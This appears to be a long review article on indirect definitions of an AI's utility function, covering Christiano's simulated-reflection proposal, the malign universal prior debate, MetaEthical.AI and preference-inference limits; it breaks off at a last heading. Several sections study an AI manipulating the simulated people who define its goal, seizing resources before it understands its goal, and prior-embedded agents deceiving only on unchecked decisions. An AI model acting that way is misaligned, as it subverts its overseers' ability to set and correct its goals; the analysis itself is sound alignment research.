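A critic with a rival proposal later questioned more generally whether any efficient method could predict U. Some hard problems have a structure that lets a program learn from solved examples, but a simulation that runs for centuries with unlimited computing power has no obvious structure of this kind, and nobody can produce solved examples of it. The critic also argued that human intuition about mathematical statements is reliable only where short proofs exist.

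Christiano agreed that no known technique could make an AI pursue such an abstract goal. But he thought that a person could try to maximise the output of an elaborate process of reflection "to the best of their abilities", without any short proofs about it, and that this might be good enough. Such an agent would have to be highly competent at short-term tasks such as gathering resources, but it could have only a vague idea of what the process would finally decide. This does not settle whether anyone could train an AI to have this motivation.

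### Influence on the simulated people

If the AI can affect U through the simulated people's predictions about the AI, it might also affect how they define U. A commenter asked whether the AI would lead them to choose a definition that was easy to maximise, and at one point considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

Suppose the simulated people are choosing between two rules for calculating the final number. Under the honest rule, they rate the real world, and the best the AI can achieve is 0.6. Under the easy rule, they return 1 if the AI prints the word "done". The AI would prefer the easy rule, so if the people run a copy of the AI and read its output before choosing a rule, that output can contain whatever argument is most likely to persuade them to choose it. If they commit to the honest rule first, the AI can affect only its score under that rule.

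Another participant replied that the AI cannot influence people who do not listen to it, so they should first do their research without running the AI or any other dangerous program. The commenter agreed that this was a good point. The precaution reverses the usual idea of confining an AI to a box, because it aims to keep the AI out of the simulation.

It is hard to keep the AI out of the simulation altogether. The simulated people need to predict the AI to reward it, and any accurate prediction depends on what the AI would do. Christiano thought that they would let the AI in once they were powerful enough to do so safely, since this is how they control it. They might, for example, simulate part of the AI to see how it would respond to different definitions of U. They would then have to reason about an agent that benefits from misleading them. Their unlimited computing power and ability to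 inspect its code give them a large advantage, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

### Harm before the AI has worked out its goal

Even before an AI has worked out which outcomes have high utility under U, it knows that resources are useful. In the marsh example, the best action was to study the question first, and studying U could require a great deal of computing power. One commenter warned that the AI might "eat the universe" to get that power, and another added that it might use up people in the process.

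One participant coined the term "eventually-Friendly AI" for a system whose goal is correct but so complicated that the system pursues general advantages long before it understands what it ultimately values. The same participant had suggested a simpler design that would create the same danger. In that design, an AI would simulate a team of researchers for a fixed number of steps and then give control of the world to whatever program they produced. If the handover worked, the researchers could solve the rest of the problem, but until then nothing would guide how the AI treated the world outside the simulation.

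A commenter who had raised several other objections did not think this one was serious for Christiano's definition, because an AI that can conclude that taking over the world would raise U can probably also conclude that the simulated people would want it to do so without destroying anything. The commenter was more worried that the AI would be unable to do anything with a realistic amount of computing power. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would carry a similar risk, since it is also too complicated for an AI to evaluate at the start. The reply was that designers who understood human values well enough to write a more direct definition might give the AI some guidance from the beginning, whereas Christiano's AI starts with none.

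This defence assumes that the AI's understanding of people develops at least as fast as its ability to acquire power. The hash argument shows that the ability to acquire power could develop first. An AI that could not recover the data would learn nothing about torture from the definition, but it could still work out that more computers would help it search.

### Whether one person could do the job

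Other critics doubted that the simulated person would produce a sensible answer. Christiano had introduced the idea with an informal example of someone thinking about a question for 100 years. A commenter imagined being kidnapped, locked in a box and told to spend a lifetime on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might become resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of the prisoner's brain would do the same. Entertainment might distract them or change their values, and if the simulation stopped as soon as they answered, they might think only about their approaching death.

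Christiano replied that unlimited computing power makes the situation much less bleak, because the person can create company and comfortable surroundings. But the first person would have to create that community alone. One critic considered this far too hard for one person, who would have to emulate other people, organise their society and prevent everyone's values from drifting, including their own. Small early decisions about the environment could also have large effects later. Someone with complete control of their surroundings could also start by creating an attractive companion and end up in a life of pleasure without answering the question.

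Christiano pointed out a less obvious way the person's values might change. Anyone who finds an infinitely powerful computer in front of them will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical. He thought this discovery would change his own views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

That could matter a great deal if people's real values are partly selfish. The simulated people might then decide that the AI should benefit them rather than the biological humans outside. The commenter who made this point noted that it applies to indirect normativity in general. When an emulation of Alice says "I want to be happy", "I" refers to the emulation rather than to Alice, so a formula that adopts the emulation's wishes needs some way to transfer them back to Alice.

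The person also has a moral reason not to use the computer to simulate every possible world and search for one like Earth. This is the easiest way to find such a world, but some of the simulated worlds would be full of suffering. A commenter argued that no moral person would run this search, even if the designers outside did not object.

The simulated person does not need to get everything right immediately. They can stop to think before each step and prepare safeguards, and the designers can choose someone who has already studied the known dangers. Still, no one can test the arrangement before relying on it. One suggested test, checking that such a process gives sensible answers under ideal conditions, would require a computer that cannot exist.

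### Moral choices in the set-up

Even if the process works as intended, its result may depend on who designed it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that Christiano's definition is far from neutral about values because it turns moral questions into technical ones. The designer must choose whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long.

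Designing the model involves similar choices. People are less charitable when they are hungry, so a designer might leave hunger out. But the ability to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer. The post's author thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, and another person would need different surroundings. Any simplification of the brain or body is therefore a decision about what matters to moral reasoning, and its effects could grow over hundreds of simulated years.

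The simulated person decides when to give a final answer, so the designer does not have to fix how long the person reflects. Christiano wanted reflection to continue until the person's views had more or less stopped changing. If people with different starting points would all reach the same conclusions, the choice of person would matter little. The blog post considers this possibility and compares the correct utility function to a bright beacon that any traveller could see from the top of a smaller hill. Its author finds the idea too uncertain to risk the future on, and would rather simulate many people and look for agreement, as in Yudkowsky's scheme.

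The post adds an argument from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose the simulated person's rating is within 0.05 of an outcome's true value for almost every plan, but the person would rate one strange plan at 1 when it is actually worth 0. A powerful maximiser will find and choose that plan. Close agreement on ordinary cases is therefore not enough, and the author would prefer solutions that involve no mathematical optimisation.

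Another complaint is that the definition postpones the work it is meant to do. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* argues that Christiano had formalised a way to hand value extrapolation over to simulated people, not value extrapolation itself. The direct route would be to find out how human brains make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards and give the resulting utility function to an AI. A critic in the original discussion compared Christiano's approach to building a city on the moon so that its inhabitants could solve global warming.

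The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody has to build the simulation. But the definition does lack a theory of what makes one change of mind an improvement and another a corruption. Some readers saw this as an advantage. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked the 2012 design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than a rival scheme did. A designer who chooses a theory of moral improvement may choose the wrong one. The definition instead leaves the judgement to the simulated person, who has time to compare all the theories, so the choice of person becomes more important.

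### The 2021 version

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a trained AI to truthfully answer questions about what it knows, including things that no camera would record and no human observer would notice. One section of the report assumes that this problem has been solved and uses the solution to define a utility function in a new way.

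The new definition replaces the person in a simulated room with a chain of people in possible futures. A woman today cannot judge the AI's effects on the next thousand years, so she judges an account of the next day instead. She can ask whether she would be safe, whether anyone would have manipulated her and whether she would trust the person she had become. The AI answers these questions about the futures it is considering, and she chooses the future person she would most like to delegate to. This will usually be a slightly later version of herself, although she may pick someone wiser. That person delegates in the same way, and after many steps the chain reaches people who understand enough to evaluate the AI's long-term plans. Their judgements determine the utility of what the AI does today.

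When a commenter asked what was wrong with the 2012 definition, Christiano said his basic concern was the difficulty behind the hash objection, which is that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about such an abstract definition of utility. The new definition relies on questions that should be much easier for an AI to answer. Some require simple predictions about human behaviour, and the others are about future events, which any power-seeking AI has to predict anyway.

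A lesser concern was that the people in the 2012 simulation are very unlike anyone who exists, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The people in the new chain live in the real world under the protection of their AI. They may consult simulated people, but the definition does not require it. Ideally, none of them could tell that they were helping to define a utility function, so nobody would face the discovery that had worried Christiano in 2012.

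He also wanted the definition to match the answers researchers could realistically hope to get from an AI. Methods for eliciting knowledge might reveal what will happen to a person tomorrow, but they seem less likely to reveal the output of a calculation too long for anyone to check, where the only evidence is a correlation between mathematics and the physical world.

The commenter doubted that the questions would remain easy, because after many rounds of delegation the chosen person might live in a world that the AI considered very unlikely, and an AI can seek power without understanding such worlds. Christiano answered that people should delegate to those who closely resemble the people who will actually exist. He thought very alien people were dangerous, partly because they are hard to predict.

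The commenter also asked how the last person in the chain could advise on today's decision, since they would be busy with their own life. Putting a copy of them in a virtual room and explaining the problem would bring back the artificial situation that the new definition was meant to avoid. Christiano answered that people in the chain should only describe what they want for their own future. Suppose an AI fails to gather resources today, and people a century later ask for something it cannot provide. Their disappointment counts against today's decision, even though they know nothing about the alternatives. The AI therefore prefers actions that would let it satisfy the people at the end of the chain.

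This fails if those people become wise enough to notice a mistake in their past. Reporting the mistake would favour a different history in which they never exist, so they might say they are satisfied. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and rate it highly for that reason. The AI would then have no incentive to prepare well, because the people in a badly prepared future would approve of it anyway. Christiano did not see how to restore the incentive without giving up the separation that protects the people who judge from being manipulated by the future they judge. He thought that many other definitions of human values had a worse version of this problem, and that the rest seemed to avoid it only by being vague about what "values" means.

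## Picking out a person as the simplest program that fits the data

Christiano's definition of utility specifies H, its model of a person's brain, as a simple program that fits data about that person. The most direct way is to define H as the shortest program that reproduces a record of the person. The record might contain questions and the person's typed replies, or brain scans taken while the person reads and answers questions. But the shortest program that reproduces the record need not be a model of the person.

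A variant of the method combines the predictions of every program that fits the record, weighted by the universal prior. Suppose only three programs fit the record, a 20-bit program that predicts the next reply is "yes" and two 21-bit programs that predict "no". The shortest program predicts "yes", but the weighted predictions are tied, because 2 × 2^(−21) = 2^(−20). Both versions go wrong if the programs with the most weight describe something other than the person.

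### A toy case in bits

Suppose the record consists of everything Alice types. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so a program that lists them at one bit each is at least 10¹⁴ bits long. If Alice typed five characters per second, day and night, for 50 years, she would produce only about 6 × 10¹⁰ bits. A program that copies out the record is therefore shorter than one that models her brain connection by connection, but it doesn't predict what she would type next. Brain scans could supply enough data to make the copy longer than the model.

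A program that simulates the entire universe and then points to Alice's keyboard may be far shorter than either. The figures below are invented, except for the place and time.

| Part of the program | Bits |
|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 2,000 |
| Starting conditions | 1,000 |
| Place and time of the keyboard | 377 |
| Rule for turning the matter there into letters | 10,000 |
| Total | 13,377 |

The observable universe contains about 3.6 × 10⁸⁹ cubic millimetres, and picking one of them takes 298 bits. It has lasted about 4.4 × 10²³ microseconds, and picking one of those takes another 79 bits. The program doesn't have to list the connections in Alice's brain, because her brain develops during the simulation.

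More data can make the problem worse. If a scanner adds one bit of noise to each of a million readings, a model of Alice's brain alone must list a million extra bits to reproduce the record. A simulation of a deterministic universe includes the scanner, so it reproduces the noise without those extra bits. But if physics involves chance, the simulation must also specify the outcomes of the relevant chance events, which could cancel its advantage.

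*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) compares four ways a program could predict what a person will type. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu suspects that the universe is easier to describe than the Earth because it began in a simpler state, but expects the rule for finding the typing within it to be very complicated.

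A universe inside another universe is the kind of detour that short programs often take, though it seems far-fetched. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which every letter of code must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. A program with 1,000 letters in ordinary Python would need 10,000 if written directly. Putting the ordinary program inside quotation marks and running it with Python's "exec" command adds only 40 letters. The shortest program in the new language then runs on ordinary Python and lacks any safety features that the new language was supposed to add.

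### Christiano's hazards

Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), published four months before his definition of utility, lists several ways this method could fail. One is that if a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially be that description of the whole universe, and the researchers will have learned nothing about the person alone.

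This is a serious problem for H, which has to answer questions that nobody asked Alice. The universe program outputs what she actually typed next, which might be a shopping list rather than an answer. Requiring the program to accept questions as input doesn't help much, because it could ignore them. To answer a new question, someone must find where the old question appears in the simulated world and work out what would have happened if the new one had been there instead. A later proposal does this with a computer file.

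Another hazard is that someone with far greater resources may be simulating the experiment. The shortest program that reproduces the record might then simulate that person's world and read Alice's replies from the simulation running inside it. Whoever runs the simulation can find out what she will say before the researchers do. If they can also alter her surroundings, they can control the results without anyone in the experiment noticing. Even if a million recorded replies were genuine, the next could be whatever the simulators wanted.

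The person could also influence the result. An agent that uses timeless decision theory, which means choosing as if for every copy of its reasoning, may realise that others are trying to model it, and may then shape its answers accordingly. Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might remove some of these hazards, but he saw no general solution.

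### The malign prior argument

Christiano later generalized the hazard of outside simulators into an argument that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with their own aims could control some of its predictions. Xu sets out the argument in detail.

The argument begins with the claim that some very simple universes produce intelligent agents. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Programmers have written the rules in as few as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that 8 more bytes could specify a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more could specify a rule for reading a particular cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, although Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

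The next premise is that the agents in such a universe can discover how simple it is. They can then infer that anyone who uses the universal prior gives noticeable weight to programs that simulate them. They control what a short program predicts by controlling the cells it would read.

They also need a reason to do so. If people in another universe use the prior to decide which AI to build, the agents could gain resources there by making the prior favour an AI that shares their values. Xu points out that a utility function meant to control the entire future would be an especially attractive target. Christiano had suggested using the universal prior to construct such a function if humanity became desperate enough, and Xu expects the result would probably represent the values of some simulated universe.

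Finally, the agents must predict well enough to compete with honest programs, but only for the people and decisions they target. Because the universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, they can concentrate on people who use a machine on which the agents' own universe has a short description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring everything else would raise the weight of the agents' predictions by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², or 30 to 40 bits.

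In Alice's case, the agents would simulate the researchers, make their cell reproduce the record exactly, and then change the replies that come after it. The program contains no instruction to switch from correct predictions to altered ones. It simulates a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide to deceive the researchers. This is the reply to the objection that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches.

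### Doubts about who could carry it out

Xu considers several objections about whether the agents could control a program's output. The simplest rules for reading data from a universe might start at the beginning of time, long before anyone evolves, or read a cell that changes too fast to control. Christiano replied that honest programs have a similar disadvantage. The rule that reads Alice's keyboard also has to start at a particular moment, so the agents' rule only needs to be simple compared with that one.

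Others doubt that the agents would have enough to gain. The agents would have to simulate many universes to find out where people use the prior, and they might prefer to use the computing power for something they value at home. Xu answers that the same computing power could bring influence in many universes. Agents with opposing aims might also cancel each other out. Xu suggests that if 100 civilisations wanted to influence the same decision, each could try with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with each other. This assumes that civilisations that cannot communicate can settle on the same arrangement.

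A more basic difficulty is that no program can compute the universal prior. If the other universe is computable, nobody in it can use the exact prior to make decisions, so the agents have to predict how people there will use some approximation. A practical approximation would probably favour fast programs over one that must simulate a universe for billions of years before anyone evolves, so the agents would gain little by influencing the exact prior.

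*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies a related conflict between two common defences of the universal prior. One is that the choice of universal machine hardly matters, because different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate. The other is that people can use computable approximations. But the approximations do not always converge, so a defender cannot rely on both. For H, the agents' influence might depend on the approximation as well as the machine. A definition can still use the exact prior, as Christiano's does, but then the AI has to predict what it would select.

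### Wyeth's change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who had criticised the argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had argued that the universal prior is a correct way to reason, so if it gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. Wyeth now thinks the prior has a flaw that attackers could exploit. People know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior does not include this assumption. It allows for observations from inside a star or a dust cloud as well as from a robot's camera, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot.

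Wyeth uses the name Predictoria for the universe where someone, the predictor, uses the prior, and Adversaria for a simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence the predictor. A program that describes Predictoria directly has to specify its physics and then the predictor's location among all its stars and dust clouds. A program that goes through Adversaria can leave out most of the information about location, because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only places where someone makes decisions.

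With the toy figures, the honest program has 13,377 bits. Suppose that Adversaria takes A bits to describe, including the rule for reading its output, and that its inhabitants simulate other universes in proportion to their simplicity. Picking out Alice's universe then takes the same 3,000 bits as before, but picking out her record from a trillion trillion important ones takes only 80. The program that goes through Adversaria therefore has A + 3,080 bits. It is shorter than the honest one if A is less than 10,297. Xu's range for such a universe is 80 to 8,000 bits. But if the rule for reading Alice's typing took 1,000 bits instead of 10,000, A would have to be less than 1,297.

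Wei Dai argued that a trillion simulations of Predictoria would together far outweigh the real one. Wyeth replied that running more simulations hardly changes their total weight, because a program has to specify which simulation it reads. Picking out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so each has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have on its own.

Wyeth still has reservations about both universes. Adversaria must be simple but evolve intelligent life fairly early, because very late moments can take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants need a lot of computing power and must care strongly about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with others like them. Predictoria must be computable, and its inhabitants must be able to work out what the simulators want, or the simulators cannot influence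 them with threats or rewards.

Experience also gives evidence against Adversaria. Its inhabitants would intervene only at important moments, which a short program can describe. Fewer than about a million moments have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so such moments become rarer over time. Each one that passes without interference makes the attack less likely, but this evidence could take many years to accumulate. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

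### Limits on length and running time

The malign prior argument relies on programs with no limit on running time. A comment on Wyeth's essay proposes considering only programs of at most N bits that run for at most T steps. The resulting predictor is computable and keeps the main guarantees of the unbounded version. If a program within these limits has a complexity of K bits, the predictor's total error exceeds that program's by at most about K bits. The commenter took this as a sign that this kind of induction is sound, and doubted that the argument would survive a careful formal treatment.

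The proposed limit on running time is meant to deny simulated civilisations the time to evolve. Another participant pointed out that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe as well, because simulating it takes so much computation. In the toy case, simulating the universe might take 2⁴⁰⁰ steps and simulating Alice's brain 2⁸⁰, so a limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would exclude the universe but not the brain. A milder remedy, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. This would penalise the universe program by only 320 bits more than the brain model, which is negligible when the brain model is 10¹⁴ bits longer.

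With a strict limit, the search might instead find an efficient program that makes predictions by its own methods. If that program pursued a goal, it could behave like the simulated civilisation without simulating a universe. The guarantee would not prevent this because it limits only the total error. If the total is capped at 1,000 bits, the predictor could give the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,024 on 100 occasions, adding 10 bits of error each time. One such mistake could be enough if it came at the right moment. The commenter replied that the predictor only has to predict well, and the two did not settle the matter.

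### Whether more data would help

In the comments on Xu's essay, Wentworth disputed the claim that agents can change the universal prior's predictions and remain competitive. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents who change the predictions make errors and lose weight, so they cannot influence anything in the long run. Wentworth noted that this guarantee fails if the world reacts to the predictions, because the world then contains something uncomputable. Better theories of predictors that are part of the world they predict might therefore solve the problem of malign agents.

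Christiano answered that the agents can predict honestly whenever someone will check the result, and deceive only on important decisions that nobody will check. Wentworth agreed that feedback was more central to the problem.

H is an extreme case because the researchers can check every reply in the record, but the utility function depends on what H would say over centuries of hypothetical reflection, which nobody will ever observe. A longer record would rule out programs that get any of the added replies wrong, but not a program whose inhabitants wait until the record ends to change its output.

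*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen and Hutter, 2021) describes a system that imitates a person and keeps getting feedback from them. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask the person what to do. One way to underestimate is to take the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives. If one hypothesis gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8, the system says "yes" with probability 0.2, says "no" with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.7. Cohen and Hutter prove that an event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge has a bounded probability under the imitator, and that the questions quickly become rare. But the person must be there to answer, and nobody can ask Alice how she would respond after a thousand years in a simulation.

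### Whether any capable predictor has the problem

In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy argues that the attack on the universal prior also threatens any AI that prefers simple explanations, can reason well about which universes are likely to exist, and has hypotheses directly about its own observations and actions. Kosoy illustrates this with a story about a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being easily learns the laws of that world but cannot explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. The best explanation it finds is that someone is simulating the world from its point of view, so it sets out to please the simulators. To do this, it only has to infer roughly what they want, without simulating their universe.

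*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) also holds that the universal prior is not essential. Both claims count against the hope that a more practical method of prediction would avoid the problem. One participant in the discussion with Kosoy replied that people rarely abandon concrete attachments for abstract arguments, and that designers could make an AI dislike such reasoning or stop when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stops at every slight conflict will never act, and that one that tolerates slight conflicts will accept the simulation hypothesis because it finds that hypothesis astronomically more probable.

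Christiano pointed out that if the attackers' hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, a system that ignores doubts below one in a billion will ignore the honest hypothesis. The honest hypothesis must be within about 30 bits of the attackers' for this threshold to work. The same applies to any imitator that consults only its leading hypotheses.

Recent designs for safe predictors may not avoid this problem. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system trained to approximate the probabilities implied by a prior and a fixed set of data, without any reward for the effects of its predictions. They prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but they measure danger using those same probabilities, which they acknowledge could be wrong if the prior is bad. If outside agents controlled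 the prior, an honest approximation would reproduce their influence.

Christiano thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents it considers, and a designer who lets that happen is using the available computing power badly. He also thought an agent with a fixed utility function could avoid the problem. Even if most copies of its experience are in simulations, the agent can act for the sake of the real world if its choices matter most there.

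This does not help if the utility function comes from applying the universal prior to a record of a person, because the agent would then have no independent standard for deciding that the simulations matter less. In Kosoy's own approach, the hypotheses describe the world as a whole instead of the agent's observations, so they no longer need extra bits to explain where the observations come from. Christiano agreed that this removes one of the attackers' advantages, but thought a utility function learned from data about a human would still be vulnerable.

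## Reading utility functions out of a model of the brain

Suppose the search for a short program succeeds and returns a faithful model of Alice's brain. Christiano's definition would let the model reflect and then type a number. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI would instead analyse the model to find out what Alice values, and what she would value if she reasoned better by her own standards. One commenter thought Ku's scheme assumed more about the nature of morality than Christiano's does.

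Ku published MetaEthical.AI in 2019 as open-source code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, the introduction to the project, calls it "AIXI for Friendliness". Like AIXI, it assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A commenter expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute. Ku answered that only Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it, although the rest would take an astronomically long time to run. About 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test, because current machines cannot do much with code meant for an infinitely powerful computer.

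### From brain states to a utility function

The program receives each brain as a rule for how its physical states lead to one another. It then looks for a decision algorithm, which describes the same brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and decisions, and for a function that translates brain states into states of that algorithm. Running the brain and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then running the algorithm. Suppose a brain has four states, where 1 and 2 translate as "thirsty" and 3 and 4 as "reaching for the glass". If the algorithm makes a thirsty agent reach for the glass, then states 1 and 2 must both lead to 3 or 4. If state 2 led back to state 1, the translation would fail.

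Many algorithms could pass this test. According to Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best one compresses the brain's transition rule well, explains as much of it as possible, has coherent probabilities, and chooses suitable means to its ends. The last two requirements are a version of the philosophical principle of charity, which is to interpret people as reasonable where the evidence allows.

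Next, the program works out what the person would value after making better decisions about what to value. Ku distinguishes ordinary preferences, which guide what someone does, from higher-order ones, which guide what they value and how they decide. The program simulates every possible continuation of the person's life and combines the utility functions that result. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order standards, and if the person in it is still recognisably the same agent. The table gives invented figures for a smoker whose standards favour careful reflection. For simplicity, each weight is the product of the three scores.

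| Continuation | Likelihood | Meets her standards | Same agent | Weight | Utility of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.2 |
| Advertising wins her over | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.9 |

If only likelihood mattered, the average utility of smoking would be 0.76. With the full weights it is 0.34.

Alice's and Bob's utility functions still use each person's own mental terms. To compare the functions, the program replaces each mental expression with the events in the world it refers to. In Ku's theory, sensory states refer to their own occurrence, and other concepts are logical and causal combinations of sensory states. Alice may think of the kettle as whatever causes a certain sight and whistle, while Bob connects it with a different sight. If one object in the world model causes all these sensations, both expressions refer to it.

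Finally, a social welfare function combines everyone's utility functions into one, which Ku compares to finding their centre of gravity. A commenter pointed out that the early version produced only a ranking of outcomes. It could not choose between a middling outcome and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have the preferences rank lotteries instead. (There are also general impossibility results about combining people's interests.)

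The same commenter noted that the compromise depends on how the world model divides up outcomes. Suppose we measure disagreement by counting the pairs of outcomes that two people rank differently. If Alice prefers tea to coffee and Bob prefers coffee to tea, they disagree about one pair. If the model distinguishes coffee in a red cup from coffee in a blue cup, they disagree about two pairs, although neither cares about the cup. Ku's first version takes this division as given, so it does not solve the problem de Blanc raised about replacing one model with another.

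### Disputed assumptions in the code

Several critics asked how the program could distinguish a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. Changes caused by noise or mere association would usually count as distortions. Ku suspects that people's standards amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which principles and particular judgements support each other, but the code does not assume this.

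The commenter who preferred Christiano's 2012 definition worried about status games, in which people gain standing by refusing to reconsider their moral views. Ku replied that such pressures are distortions, which the program avoids, and that they are a worse problem for Christiano because his definition simulates the entire person, biases included. But Ku's program simulates whole people too. Ku first tried to extract the higher-order standards and apply them directly, but gave this up because the brain seemed too messy. The program therefore depends on the weights to keep biases out, and they do not help if refusing to reconsider is itself one of the person's higher-order standards.

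Another commenter questioned whether a brain contains enough information to determine what its thoughts are about. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends and opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell whether the device heats or cools the room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that very simple systems refer only to their own sensory states, but that a brain refers to outside things when that interpretation best explains how it reasons about the causes of its sensations.

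Ku expects a real AI to estimate the program's result from whatever data it has about people, rather than run the program. The code would define what the AI was trying to estimate.

### The same behaviour with opposite values

Most research on learning preferences starts from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions, usually by assuming that the person chooses well apart from some random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), therefore split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill and bias. A pair fits the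 person's policy π if

p(R) = π

Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening. At least three pairs fit.

| Agent | Reward for the drink she takes | Reward for the other drink | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Takes the drink with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, whatever the rewards |

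All three agents do the same thing in every situation, so observing the woman further can't distinguish them. But a machine that orders her breakfast should choose coffee if she is the rational agent and tea if she is the anti-rational one. If she has no preferences, it doesn't matter which the machine chooses.

The general theorem is that every reward function fits every policy π, because the planner could be a habit that produces π whatever the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a no-free-lunch result and compare it to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

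A machine cannot avoid large losses by choosing cautiously. If it orders coffee and the woman wanted tea, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever drink she wanted, which is half of the greatest possible loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the greatest possible loss.

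This ambiguity differs from two that researchers already knew about. One is the arbitrary scale of any utility function, which is harmless. The other disappears if one observes an optimal agent in enough different environments. When the agent's rationality is unknown, even complete knowledge of its behaviour in every environment is not enough to determine its utility function.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the true one

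Mindermann and Armstrong show that assuming simple explanations are more likely does not help much here, even when they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. No-free-lunch theorems usually matter much less under that assumption, and the anti-rational tea drinker does seem contrived.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the woman's true planner and reward. A few more lines of code can apply the planner to the reward, which gives her policy. A few more can turn that policy into a degenerate pair, either a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero, or a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else. Both degenerate pairs therefore have programs of at most K + c bits, where c is small. So does the pair that reverses the sign of the true reward and has the planner reverse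 it back.

This alone does not show that a search for the simplest pair would go wrong. If reversing the signs takes 10 extra bits, the universal prior gives the opposite pair only about a thousandth of the true pair's weight. Mindermann and Armstrong treat such small differences in complexity as ties because the differences depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for finding the lowest value, but none for finding the highest, could make the anti-rational reading simpler.

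Mindermann and Armstrong's larger claim is that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They state it as a conjecture, because a precise definition of a "reasonable" account of a person would already solve most of the problem. Such an account has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. An account of this bias must explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument or when questions are reordered, so an account of someone's biases depends partly on who writes it.

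One critic replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, and these also allow degenerate explanations, such as an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Most people still expect simplicity to lead to the right laws. Similarly, the true planner and reward might be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. The complexity of the true pair does not refute this, because the behaviour is complex too.

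Armstrong answered that the degenerate pairs contain no information about which choices are biased, so the true pair must contain something extra. The critic thought this confused information with program length, since a short program can determine many facts. Another participant accepted the comparison with physics but expected the outcomes to differ, because physics may work by simple laws, whereas it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove everything they did. The critic partly agreed, expecting that the simplest account of a brain would have many components and that people would need philosophy to decide which components counted as values.

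### A prediction in the slot for utility

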